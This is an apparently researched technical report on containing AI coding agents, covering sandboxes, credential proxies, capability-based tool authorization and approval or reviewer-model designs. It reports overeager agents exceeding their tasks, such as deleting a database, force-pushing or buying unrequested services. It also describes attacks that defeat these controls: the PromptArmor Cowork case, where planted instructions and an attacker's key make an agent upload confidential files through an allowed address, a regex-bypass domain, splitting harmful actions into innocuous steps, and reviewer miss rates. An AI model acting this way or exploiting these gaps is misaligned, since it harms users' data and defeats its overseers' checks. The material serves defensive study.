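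Claude Code on a developer's own machine offers something similar, called masking. Commands receive a placeholder instead of the real credential, and the proxy replaces it with the real value in requests to hosts the developer has approved. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this. On macOS, the sandbox can mask environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts) but blocks credential files, so tools that log in with those files stop working.

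Masking a token prevents its theft but not its misuse. If the real token allows deleting a database, the proxy will attach it to a deletion request. The agent at PocketOS could have done the same damage with a masked token, provided Railway's address was on the approved list. The Git proxy protects against more because it also checks what the request would do.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic has built three quite different containment systems for its own products, and in May 2026 it described what went wrong with them. Willison (2026), who complains that sandboxes are rarely documented thoroughly, praised the account.

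Claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The agent can't damage the user's computer because it has no access to it. The design is mainly meant to protect Anthropic's own systems and to protect its customers from one another. The drawbacks are that the agent can't open files on the user's machine and that files in the container last only for the session.

Claude Code would be of little use with those limits, since developers want it to work on their own files. At first it asked for approval before every write, command or connection. Anthropic then added the process sandbox so that commands could run inside the boundary without a prompt. In the company's internal use, prompts fell by 84%. That figure measures convenience, so readers also need to know what the sandbox blocks, because one that permitted everything could reduce prompts even further.

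The boundary also has to exist before the agent reads anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust its folder. This happened because Claude Code read the project's settings during start-up. Anthropic fixed it by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts before reading those settings.

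Cowork's users typically can't judge a shell command, so Anthropic gave them a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgment. Code runs in a VM that can access the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder, but nothing else on the computer. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and for each session the VM gets a limited token that Anthropic can revoke separately.

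At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the VM. Nothing outside the VM had the authority to run a command without the sandbox, so neither a manipulative prompt nor a tired user's approval could cause one to run that way. But whenever the VM failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop onto the host and left only code execution in the VM, so that the agent could still respond and help find the fault. It also moved out the connectors installed on the user's computer, partly because they were hard to audit inside the VM. Anthropic says that moving the loop reduced security only slightly, since the VM still controls the code. Even so, Anthropic gave up some of Cowork's original isolation to make it reliable, and other companies will probably face pressure to do the same.

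Anthropic's stated rule is to match the isolation to how well the user can supervise the agent. In these three designs, the choice of isolation depended more on who was using the product and what they needed than on which Claude model was running.

### The leak through an approved address

In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release as a preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that an attacker could steal files from it without breaking the VM. In the demonstration, a user shared a folder of confidential real estate documents, then added a file with hidden instructions. The agent followed the instructions and sent a loan estimate to the attacker without asking for approval.

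Cowork blocked most of the internet but had to allow Anthropic's own address, because the product can't work without it. The service at that address also accepts file uploads. The hidden instructions included an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent used it to upload the file. The proxy let the file through because the destination was on its list of allowed addresses, without checking whose account would receive it.

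PromptArmor adds that the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but a variant worked on Opus 4.5, which resists injection better. Switching to Opus 4.5 would have made the theft harder but still possible.

Anthropic fixed it with another proxy, inside the VM, which intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the VM's own session token, so a request with the attacker's key now fails. The proxy has to be inside the VM because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. This placement doesn't meet Microsoft's condition that controls belong outside the agent's environment, and an agent that gained full control of the VM could presumably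 tamper with the proxy.

Anthropic now suggests treating each entry on its list as a "capability grant" rather than a filter on destinations, as it had before, since permitting an address permits every function the agent can use there. For the software company, approving GitHub's address would let the agent push code to the company's repository, but also to a stranger's repository with a stranger's token. Approving a package registry for downloads may also permit publishing, if the registry uses one address for both. The company should therefore write down which actions it allows at each address and under whose account, and have a proxy refuse all others.

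### What isolation hides from security staff

Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Corporate customers asked Anthropic why theirs couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork. The VM that confines the agent also prevents the software from inspecting what the agent does, so the whole agent appears as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

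Isolation doesn't always have to reduce visibility this much. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* says the sandbox can stream a program's actions to an outside threat-detection service as they happen. A company can also monitor the network boundary, which everything the agent sends has to cross. AISI's security team caught its July incident by noticing unusual data transfers out of the research systems.

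Better visibility wouldn't necessarily have exposed the Cowork leak. Anthropic observes that when hidden instructions get an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. A company that buys a sealed VM should ask about live monitoring before deploying it, but should put more effort into restricting what the permitted connections can do.

### The coding agent after isolation

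The software company could run its coding agent in a microVM on the developer's laptop and give the agent a separate copy of the repository. A proxy holds the GitHub token and accepts pushes only to a branch reserved for the agent. The test database moves into the microVM because the database client couldn't connect through the proxy. Packages come from an internal mirror that allows only downloads. The agent can contact only one other service, the model's provider, through a proxy that rejects other customers' keys. The scores below use the same scale as the inventory, starting from the column for a laptop with open internet access.

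| What the agent could reach | Score before | What changes | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 10 | It can write only to its own branch and has no open route for a leak | 2 |
| Test database | 1 | The company moves it into the microVM | 1 |
| Production database | 10 | No credential and no connection | None |
| Package registry | 9 | No publishing token; downloads come from the mirror | None |
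| Cloud credentials | 10 | The company leaves them out of the microVM | None |
| Deployment agent | 10 | The proxy refuses pushes to the main branch | 1, for a bad proposal |

The highest score falls from 10 to 2 without anyone having to measure the model. The new scores depend on the microVM containing the agent, the proxies working, and a developer reading the agent's changes before running or merging them. The proxies need the closest testing because the company built them itself and few people have tried to break them.

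This arrangement is enough for an agent that fixes bugs using made-up records, but not once the company adds the tool that queries the production database. A request for one order and a request for every customer's address can use the same connection and credential, so a network rule will either permit both or block both.

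## Authorizing each tool call with capabilities and policies

To control the query tool, the company needs to check each call's arguments, which the harness receives before the call runs. Common agent frameworks tend to omit this check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited a set of frameworks and found that they let a developer choose which tools exist, but by default don't check whether a particular call is allowed.

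### Access lists and capability tokens

Most computer systems control access by giving each resource a list of who may use it and checking the identity of whoever is asking. Dennis and Van Horn described an alternative in 1966, in which each running computation holds a set of capabilities. Each capability points to one object and states what the computation may do with it. The computation can't act on anything else, so its access depends on which capabilities it holds rather than on a lookup of its identity.

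Capability tokens would have protected Tymshare's billing file. A user who wanted debugging output would have given the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler would have used that token to write the output. The user had no token for the billing file, so entering its name would not have let the compiler overwrite it. The compiler would have kept its own token for the statistics file and used it only to write statistics.

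Watson and colleagues brought this idea to Unix in 2010 with Capsicum. Unix programs already hold something close to a capability, the file descriptor, which the kernel gives a program when it opens a file. Under Capsicum, a program can enter a mode in which it can no longer open files by their global names. It can then reach files only through descriptors it holds or receives, and each descriptor can be limited to certain operations, such as reading.

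A token's holder can also pass on only part of its access, which is called attenuation. For example, a program that can read and write a file can give another program a token that only allows reading. An owner can also take access back. Critics once argued that capability systems couldn't do this, but Miller, Yee and Shapiro answer that the owner can hand out a token for a small forwarding program instead of the file, and switch the forwarder off later. If every call passes through one gateway, the gateway can simply refuse cancelled tokens.

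### How AgentCap authorizes a call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, apply these ideas to agents. The model still chooses the call. It proposes a tool and arguments, and declares an intent from a fixed list, such as paying a bill. A policy engine outside the model then checks seven conditions in order:

1. The system has not suspended the agent for earlier suspicious behavior.
2. The tool appears in the policy's catalog.
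3. Protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits this tool for the declared intent.
5. The agent's trust score, which drops after each refusal, is high enough for this tool.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens, in this session, for any tools the policy requires first.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds.

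If all seven hold, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and intent, and sets an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. The agent sends the token with its call to a gateway. The gateway verifies the signature, checks that the token is still valid and has calls left, and compares the agent, action and resource with those in the token. It forwards the call to the tool only if these checks pass. Each step typically takes less than 0.2 milliseconds.

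Declaring an intent only prevents the agent from using a token for any other purpose. A hijacked model can still declare any intent the policy accepts, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that the declaration is not evidence of good behavior.

### The "send money" grant

In AgentCap's banking policy, the grant for sending money covers one transfer within 30 seconds. To receive it, the agent must have a trust score of at least 0.8, declare that it is paying a bill or sending a payment, and already hold a token for reading the balance. The grant also belongs to a group of financial permissions that the policy can forbid in combination with others.

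None of this stops a hijacked agent from making one well-formed payment to a thief. The token authorizes transfers from the account but doesn't restrict the recipient, which the model fills in as ordinary text. As with the compiler, one party supplies the name and another supplies the authority.

AgentCap therefore checks where the recipient came from. The policy's author marks the user's instruction and selected fields that the application controls as trusted. Free text, such as the note on an incoming transaction, is untrusted. AgentCap records which sources each value came from. If a recipient appears only in untrusted text, the engine refuses the token. If the user wrote "pay Dana what I owe her", the payment can go through even if Dana's name also appears in a stranger's message.

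The check is harder to apply when the user asks the agent to pay an attached invoice. The payee may appear only in the invoice, so the engine refuses the payment unless the policy's author has marked that field as trusted, and then a forged invoice passes too. The check also depends on the system running the same call that was approved. The token doesn't contain the recipient, so AgentCap relies on its own software to send the gateway the arguments that the engine approved. Silverlock explicitly requires the harness to freeze the whole request when checking it and then run exactly that request.

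AgentCap also lets one agent delegate a token to another in the same session. The new token can't last longer or allow more calls than the original, and it must allow fewer further delegations. The gateway verifies every delegation in the chain back to the policy engine. An agent gains no authority just by receiving a message.

This is a limited form of attenuation, because the action and resource must stay the same. A lead agent with a token for the whole orders table can't give its helper a token for one order. The developer would have to define single orders as a separate resource.

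### What the tests found

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two prompt injection benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked versions. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases with attacks meant to cause direct harm or steal data. They ran two OpenAI models, neither current, with and without AgentCap.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
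|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of about a point, such as GPT-4o's apparent gain on AgentDojo, may be due to chance. The drop in successful attacks is far too large to be explained that way. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew the policy could look for its gaps. The researchers leave testing against such an attacker to future work.

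AgentCap probably reduces task completion by more than the table shows. When nobody was attacking, which is the usual situation, it reduced completion by 2.0 to 7.2 points, with the largest loss for GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo. The researchers also knew the users' tasks when they wrote the AgentDojo policies, whereas a company has to write its policy before it knows what its users will ask for. The security results are still reasonably fair, because the researchers froze the policies before the runs and included no rules against particular attacks.

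Under the same policies, some attacks still succeeded against GPT-4o, but none did against GPT-5.4. Some of the successful attacks only required the model to write something, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or values from a field that nobody had labeled. Where a policy has such gaps, whether an attack succeeds depends on how well the model itself resists it.

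### Letting a model write the policy

A developer can write policies for a banking assistant with eleven tools, but a general assistant gets too many kinds of requests for a developer to cover them all. Several designs therefore have a model write a policy for each task.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, in which a model writes the policy before the agent starts work. The model sees the user's request and other trusted information, such as file names and email addresses, but no text from strangers. Ordinary code then enforces the policy. An agent completed an average of 14 of 20 office tasks with no policy, 12 with Conseca, and none under a fixed rule against changing anything. Conseca blocked the agent from following a planted email's instruction to forward messages, except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

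Keeping the policy writer away from untrusted text protects it, but also prevents it from tailoring the policy to what that text legitimately requires. If the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a manager's email, the policy writer has no access to those instructions.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; revised May 2026) handles this by changing the policy as the agent works. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts only to that name.

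A solver, a program that can settle logical questions exactly, compares each proposal with the current policy. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change can skip approval only if the current policy already allows every call the new one would. Adding the Slack tool fails this test and needs approval, while limiting the recipient passes. If injected text tricks the model into proposing a policy that allows an email to an attacker, that change also fails the test. The agent's access therefore can't grow unnoticed, though whoever approves expansions can still make a mistake.

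On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions. The main experiment approved every expansion automatically, so the guarantee didn't contribute to the reduction, which mostly shows that GPT-4o wrote good policies. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

Researchers disagree about whether Progent interferes with ordinary work. Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful as before. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran the released version on AgentDojo with no attack present, the agent completed 68.0% of tasks, compared with 78.4% under AgentCap. They say this is because Progent's generated rules often allowed only the argument values that the task had suggested. These figures come from a competitor, and they compare policies written by GPT-4o with policies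 written by people. Still, the explanation is plausible, and much the same problem appeared in a separate experiment.

In that experiment, *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) derived a list of permitted tools from the user's objective alone. The list cut attack success by about 93%, but at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that wasn't on it. A version that also restricted arguments, but let the agent look up the user's own data freely, blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks. Allowing those lookups weakened security only slightly in this benchmark because nearly every attack caused harm through a write or an external call. A company should be more cautious about exempting lookups in a database of other people's records.

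### Asking the user for scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver, rather than a model, to decide which permissions an agent needs. It builds on OAuth, the protocol behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your email. OAuth divides a service's functions into scopes, some of which include others. The agent submits its plan, the solver finds the smallest set of scopes that covers it, and the user approves any new ones, much like approving an app's permissions on a phone.

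When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the smallest set instead, commercial models reached 70–83% of the optimum and open-source models 20–34%. The solver also found six real connectors that requested more than they needed. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm something at rates from 18% to 60%, depending on the kind of user.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the smallest set of permissions for a task isn't always unique. Suppose one scope lets an agent read all mail, and another lets it read and change messages under one label. Either might be enough for the task, and neither contains the other. MiniScope's solver picks between such sets with a cost formula, so whoever chose the formula has in effect decided whether reading all mail is worse than changing the messages under one label.

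Scopes are also too coarse for many tasks. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) notes that a scope can permit transfers but can't permit only a $100 transfer to Bob. Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope offers no protection against misuse within a scope the user has granted. For the software company, a scope for reading orders would cover every order.

### Hiding tools until the agent needs them

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) first identifies which tools an agent really has by reading its code and running it, then labels each tool as low-risk or high-risk. Low-risk tools mostly stay available. When the agent proposes only high-risk calls, the system makes exactly those tools available, and a second model judges each call against a summary of the task so far. The filter therefore does little to stop a hijacked agent that requests one dangerous tool, so blocking the call depends on the second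 model. That model isn't given the agent's reasoning, but its summary draws on tool outputs, which may contain an attacker's text. On the AgentDojo benchmark, AgenTRIM allowed fewer successful attacks than any of the built-in defenses, and the agent completed more tasks than it did unprotected.

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use fixed conditions instead of a judge. In their method, risk-aware causal gating, the model can't see a risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted step has established a particular fact. The tool for sending email, for example, stays hidden until something has confirmed the recipient. To choose a route to the goal, the method scores each one:

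score = number of steps + λ × total risk penalty

The penalty is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk tool, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With the default λ of 2, a high-risk step counts as much as nine low-risk ones. When λ was 0.5, the agent failed half the tasks that required authorization, because the method kept choosing a short route through a tool that it then withheld from the agent.

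In tests on seven models, injected instructions triggered a high-risk call in 25% of trials when the method ignored risk and in none with the full method. The figures were the same for every model because of how Iyer and Suresh Babu built the benchmark. A quarter of its tasks had a dangerous shortcut, and a model can't call a tool that the system has withheld. When the attacker could forge the confirmation, the rate returned to 25%. The method is only as reliable as the step that establishes the fact, and some of the benchmark's steps are weak. For example, reading an email counts as approval to delete it.

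### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes how the agent itself works. According to Tsai and Bagdasarian, a model that never sees untrusted text writes the plan in a limited form of Python. A special interpreter runs the plan, tracks which values came from untrusted sources and applies capability-based rules to each call. Untrusted text can end up in a variable but can't add a step to the plan. Christodorescu and colleagues see another advantage in writing the plan as code, because analysts already have methods for checking what code does with data.

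The drawback is rigidity. Betser and colleagues compared published results and found that few attacks succeed against CaMeL but that its usefulness is very low. A bug-fixing agent would also be hard to run this way, because it has to read the code before it can plan the repair.

| Design | What it decides | Who sets the rules | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | Whether to issue a token for this call | A developer, for each application | Arguments or fields that nobody labeled |
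| Progent | Whether the tool and arguments match the current rules | A model; someone approves expansions | Rules that are too tight, or a careless approval |
| MiniScope | Which scopes the task needs | The service defines scopes; the user approves them | Any misuse within a scope |
| Conseca | Whether the arguments match the task's policy | A model that sees only trusted information | Steps that depend on untrusted text |
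| AgenTRIM | Which tools are available, and whether a risky call fits the task | A risk label for each tool, and a model as judge | An error by the judge |
| Risk-aware causal gating | Whether the model can see a risky tool yet | A developer, for each tool | Forged confirmation, or bad arguments afterwards |
| CaMeL | Which data may go into which call | A developer; a model writes the plan | Harmful content in a planned step |

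### Errors in the policy

All these designs enforce a policy even when it is wrong. Conseca's paper accidentally includes an example. A sample policy, written by a language model, is supposed to allow replies only to colleagues, but its pattern just looks for "@work.com" in the recipient's address. The pattern as printed doesn't require the address to end there, so bob@work.com.attacker.example would pass. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest replacing such patterns with a simpler language, and they have the model explain each rule so that a person can review it. In this case the explanation sounds fine, so a reviewer would have to read the pattern itself to find the error.

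Policies can also be too strict without anyone noticing. AgentCap includes an analyzer that checks policies before deployment. In a customer-service policy, it found that the agent could never delete a customer because one rule required a permission that another excluded. The analyzer can find contradictions and dangerous pairs, but it can't detect that someone trusted the wrong field.

Silverlock recommends writing one policy for each kind of task and reusing it. When a task starts, software narrows the policy to what the user who requested the task is allowed to do, and nothing can widen it until the task ends. This gives people far fewer policies to review than Conseca or Progent would generate. The approach suits a company whose agent does the same few jobs every day, as the bug-fixing agent nearly does.

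### The shell

Rules about tools and arguments work well when each tool does one thing, but a shell command can do almost anything. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a harness for coding agents. Before the agent reads any of the repository, CapScope sets the maximum permissions for the task. Three of its four tools read or change files at a stated path, which a rule can check easily. The fourth runs shell commands. CapScope recognizes common programs for reading and searching files, but it can't determine in general what a command will do, especially one that runs files the agent can edit.

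The version of Progent that users can add without changing the agent has a similar gap. It sits between the agent and its outside connectors, so it can't check calls to the agent's built-in tools, which in coding agents often include the shell.

Christodorescu and colleagues observe that rules must apply at a level where actions have a clear meaning. Rules about mouse clicks, for example, are nearly useless for controlling a browser agent, but the requests the browser sends to a website show what the agent is doing. The same reasoning suggests leaving the shell general but putting nothing valuable within its reach, and providing a separate narrow tool for each sensitive resource. Silverlock wants both the harness and the network to enforce limits, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose everything.

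### Permitted calls that still do harm

An agent can cause harm even when the rules permit every call it makes. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an agent whose plan is to find a company report on the web, summarize it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can't change the plan, but can put a phishing message in the report, and the agent will deliver it. In a related attack, which Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope, someone persuades a shopping agent to prefer one permitted product over another.

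Harm can also build up over many calls. A thousand emails may do harm even if each one is harmless, but Conseca checks each action without considering earlier ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that a hijacked agent could anticipate the policy and split a harmful action into steps that each look innocent. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting such accumulated effects one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

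There are partial remedies. AgentCap limits the number of calls and forbids some combinations. In Silverlock's design, an agent loses some of its permissions when it reads protected data. The harness withholds the database's answer from the model until it has closed the outside connections that the policy lists. This stops an agent from reading customers' records and then sending them to an outside address, provided someone classified the records as protected.

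The published tests concentrate on prompt injection and largely don't measure mistakes the model makes without being attacked. For example, if a user has two friends called Dana and the model pays the wrong one, checking where the recipient came from won't catch the mistake, because the source is trusted and the token is valid.

### A grant for the query tool

The company could write a grant that lets its coding agent make at most five lookups in the orders table per bug report. Each lookup would return one order, without names or addresses. A gateway outside the microVM holds the database credential, so the shell can't use it.

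The order number usually comes from the bug report, and AgentCap's check would reject it because a customer wrote the report. If the company marked the whole report as trusted, an attacker could name any order. A better solution is to add an order field to the report form and have the company's system fill it with a choice from the logged-in customer's orders. The company can then trust that field, and an attacker can only make the agent look up the attacker's own orders.

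This tool scores at most 6 on the damage scale, for an irreversible leak that affects one customer. A tool that could read the whole table would score 9. The grant limits the damage equally for the cheap model and the expensive one. But the grant is too narrow for investigating some bugs, such as one that appears only when two customers order the last item at the same moment. For those, the agent has to ask someone for wider access.

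## Choosing which actions need approval, and by whom

The coding agent sometimes needs to see more orders than its grant allows. The company could ask the developer at the laptop or the person responsible for the database to decide whether to allow it. It could also leave the decision to a reviewer model, a second model that allows or blocks an agent's actions before they run, or refuse every such request automatically. Agent products let a company decide most of these cases in advance through rules and modes.

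### Asking and reaching

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets a matching action run, an ask rule prompts the user first, and a deny rule blocks the action. The software company could allow the command that runs the tests, ask before any push, and deny publishing. According to Anthropic's current documentation, these rules match a shell command as written, so a rule against pushing may not catch a script that pushes.

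The permission mode decides what happens to actions that no rule covers:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project, and read-only commands | The user decides |
| Accept edits | The same, plus edits and common file commands inside the project | The user decides |
| Plan | Research for a written plan | Edits wait until the user approves the plan |
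| Auto | Reading, and edits inside the project | A reviewer model decides |
| Don't ask | The same as Manual | Claude Code denies it |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Deny rules still block |

Interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default on every plan, though older models can't use it.

None of these modes limits what a command can reach once it runs. If the developer approves a test script that reads the cloud credentials, only a sandbox can block that access.

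OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, keeps these two matters in separate settings. As OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains, the sandbox mode sets what commands can technically do, and the approval policy sets when Codex must stop and ask. Some common combinations are:

| Sandbox mode and approval policy | What Codex can do unasked | When it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only, never ask | Read files | Never |
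| Read-only, ask on request | Read files | Before edits, commands or network access |
| Workspace-write, ask on request | Read, edit and run commands in the project | Before editing elsewhere or using the network |
| Full access, no approvals | Anything the user's account can do | Never |

Codex never asks for approval in the setups in the first and last rows, yet one is about the safest available and the other is the most dangerous. The number of approval prompts is therefore a poor guide to how safe an agent is.

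Another setting determines who answers approval prompts. The user answers them by default, but a company can send them to a reviewer model called Auto-review instead. Doing so doesn't change the sandbox.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review that compares research proposals with five commercial agents, argues that the only alternative to constant prompts is often a reviewer model that users have little or no control over. That criticism seems a little harsh for the current versions of these two products, since both let a company add its own rules to the reviewer's instructions.

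### How closely people read the prompts

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August they accepted 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That suggests they read plans more closely than permission prompts, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design.

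Anthropic then directly tested how much attention people pay to permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's reviewer model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer model missed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

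The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so they make up more of the later sample. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Even so, missing about five out of six dangerous commands early in a session is a poor result.

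Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 on the 0 to 10 harm scale, using sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged from accounts that allow this use of their data. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen auto mode for different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often such harm occurs overall.

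Anthropic, which makes the reviewer model that performed best, ran or commissioned all of this research. An independent study found human reviewers more effective than this research did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

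Yan's study used only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, which probably explains much of the difference from 13.6%. Some of the approvals were also reasonable. For example, 88% of this group let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which a user is free to add to the job.

In a second group, a model handled routine actions and referred suspicious ones to the user. It referred all seven, and users approved 46% of them. Detecting a problem does little good if the user then approves the action. Participants in a third group wrote standing rules before the day began, covering spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and, when prompted, approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. This group blocked only about 40% of the seven. An "ask" rule postpones the decision, and Yan's results give no reason to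 expect users to decide better later.

Developers' accounts are closer to Anthropic's picture. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, which was not significantly different from the others. Those who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents did so more often than those who hadn't.

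The survey relies on self-reported habits from an unrepresentative sample, but it still gives companies reason not to assume that their most careful code reviewer is also careful with approval prompts. However, Wu and colleagues did find that developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without scrutiny.

The content of the approval prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve everything. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but whether to approve it depends on what is in the script.

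Users who keep approving the same thing may just be tired, but a "don't ask again" button treats their repeated approvals as a stable preference. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and concluded that products shouldn't treat repeated approvals that way.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is Anthropic's alternative to these prompts. For each action, Claude Code goes through the following steps:

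1. It applies the user's rules, but suspends any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command. Otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip review.
2. It allows read-only tools and most file edits inside the project, which developers can check afterwards through version control. Edits to certain sensitive files, such as Git's settings, still need review.
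3. It sends everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, to the reviewer model. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the quick check flags the action, the model considers the same information again and reasons before it decides.
5. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

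The reviewer model receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might contain arguments that a deletion is safe or that the user has already agreed to it. It also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, which may contain an attacker's text. As a result, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer model can't check whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

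Anthropic published error rates for this pipeline in March 2026:

| | Benign actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls by employees) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but misses about five more of the 52 dangerous actions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage those five could do. The sample is also small, and it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because the cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

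In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. The request is related to the force-push but doesn't authorize it. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to fix this, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

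Under the current documentation, a user who wants to clear a block must name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch for a force-push, and the approval normally covers one action. Anthropic's later tests don't show how far the 17% has fallen because they used different cases. In one test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer model.

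OpenAI's Auto-review is narrower because it reviews only actions that need approval, mainly those that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After these denials, the agent found a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3, so users were interrupted 3 times rather than 720. Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behavior.

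Most of that convenience comes from the sandbox, which made review unnecessary for nine in ten actions. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look benign, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

### When nobody has stated the limits

Outside researchers have measured much higher miss rates. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 operations tasks whose limits were deliberately left unclear. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to test Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and the reviewer models approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded what the task allowed.

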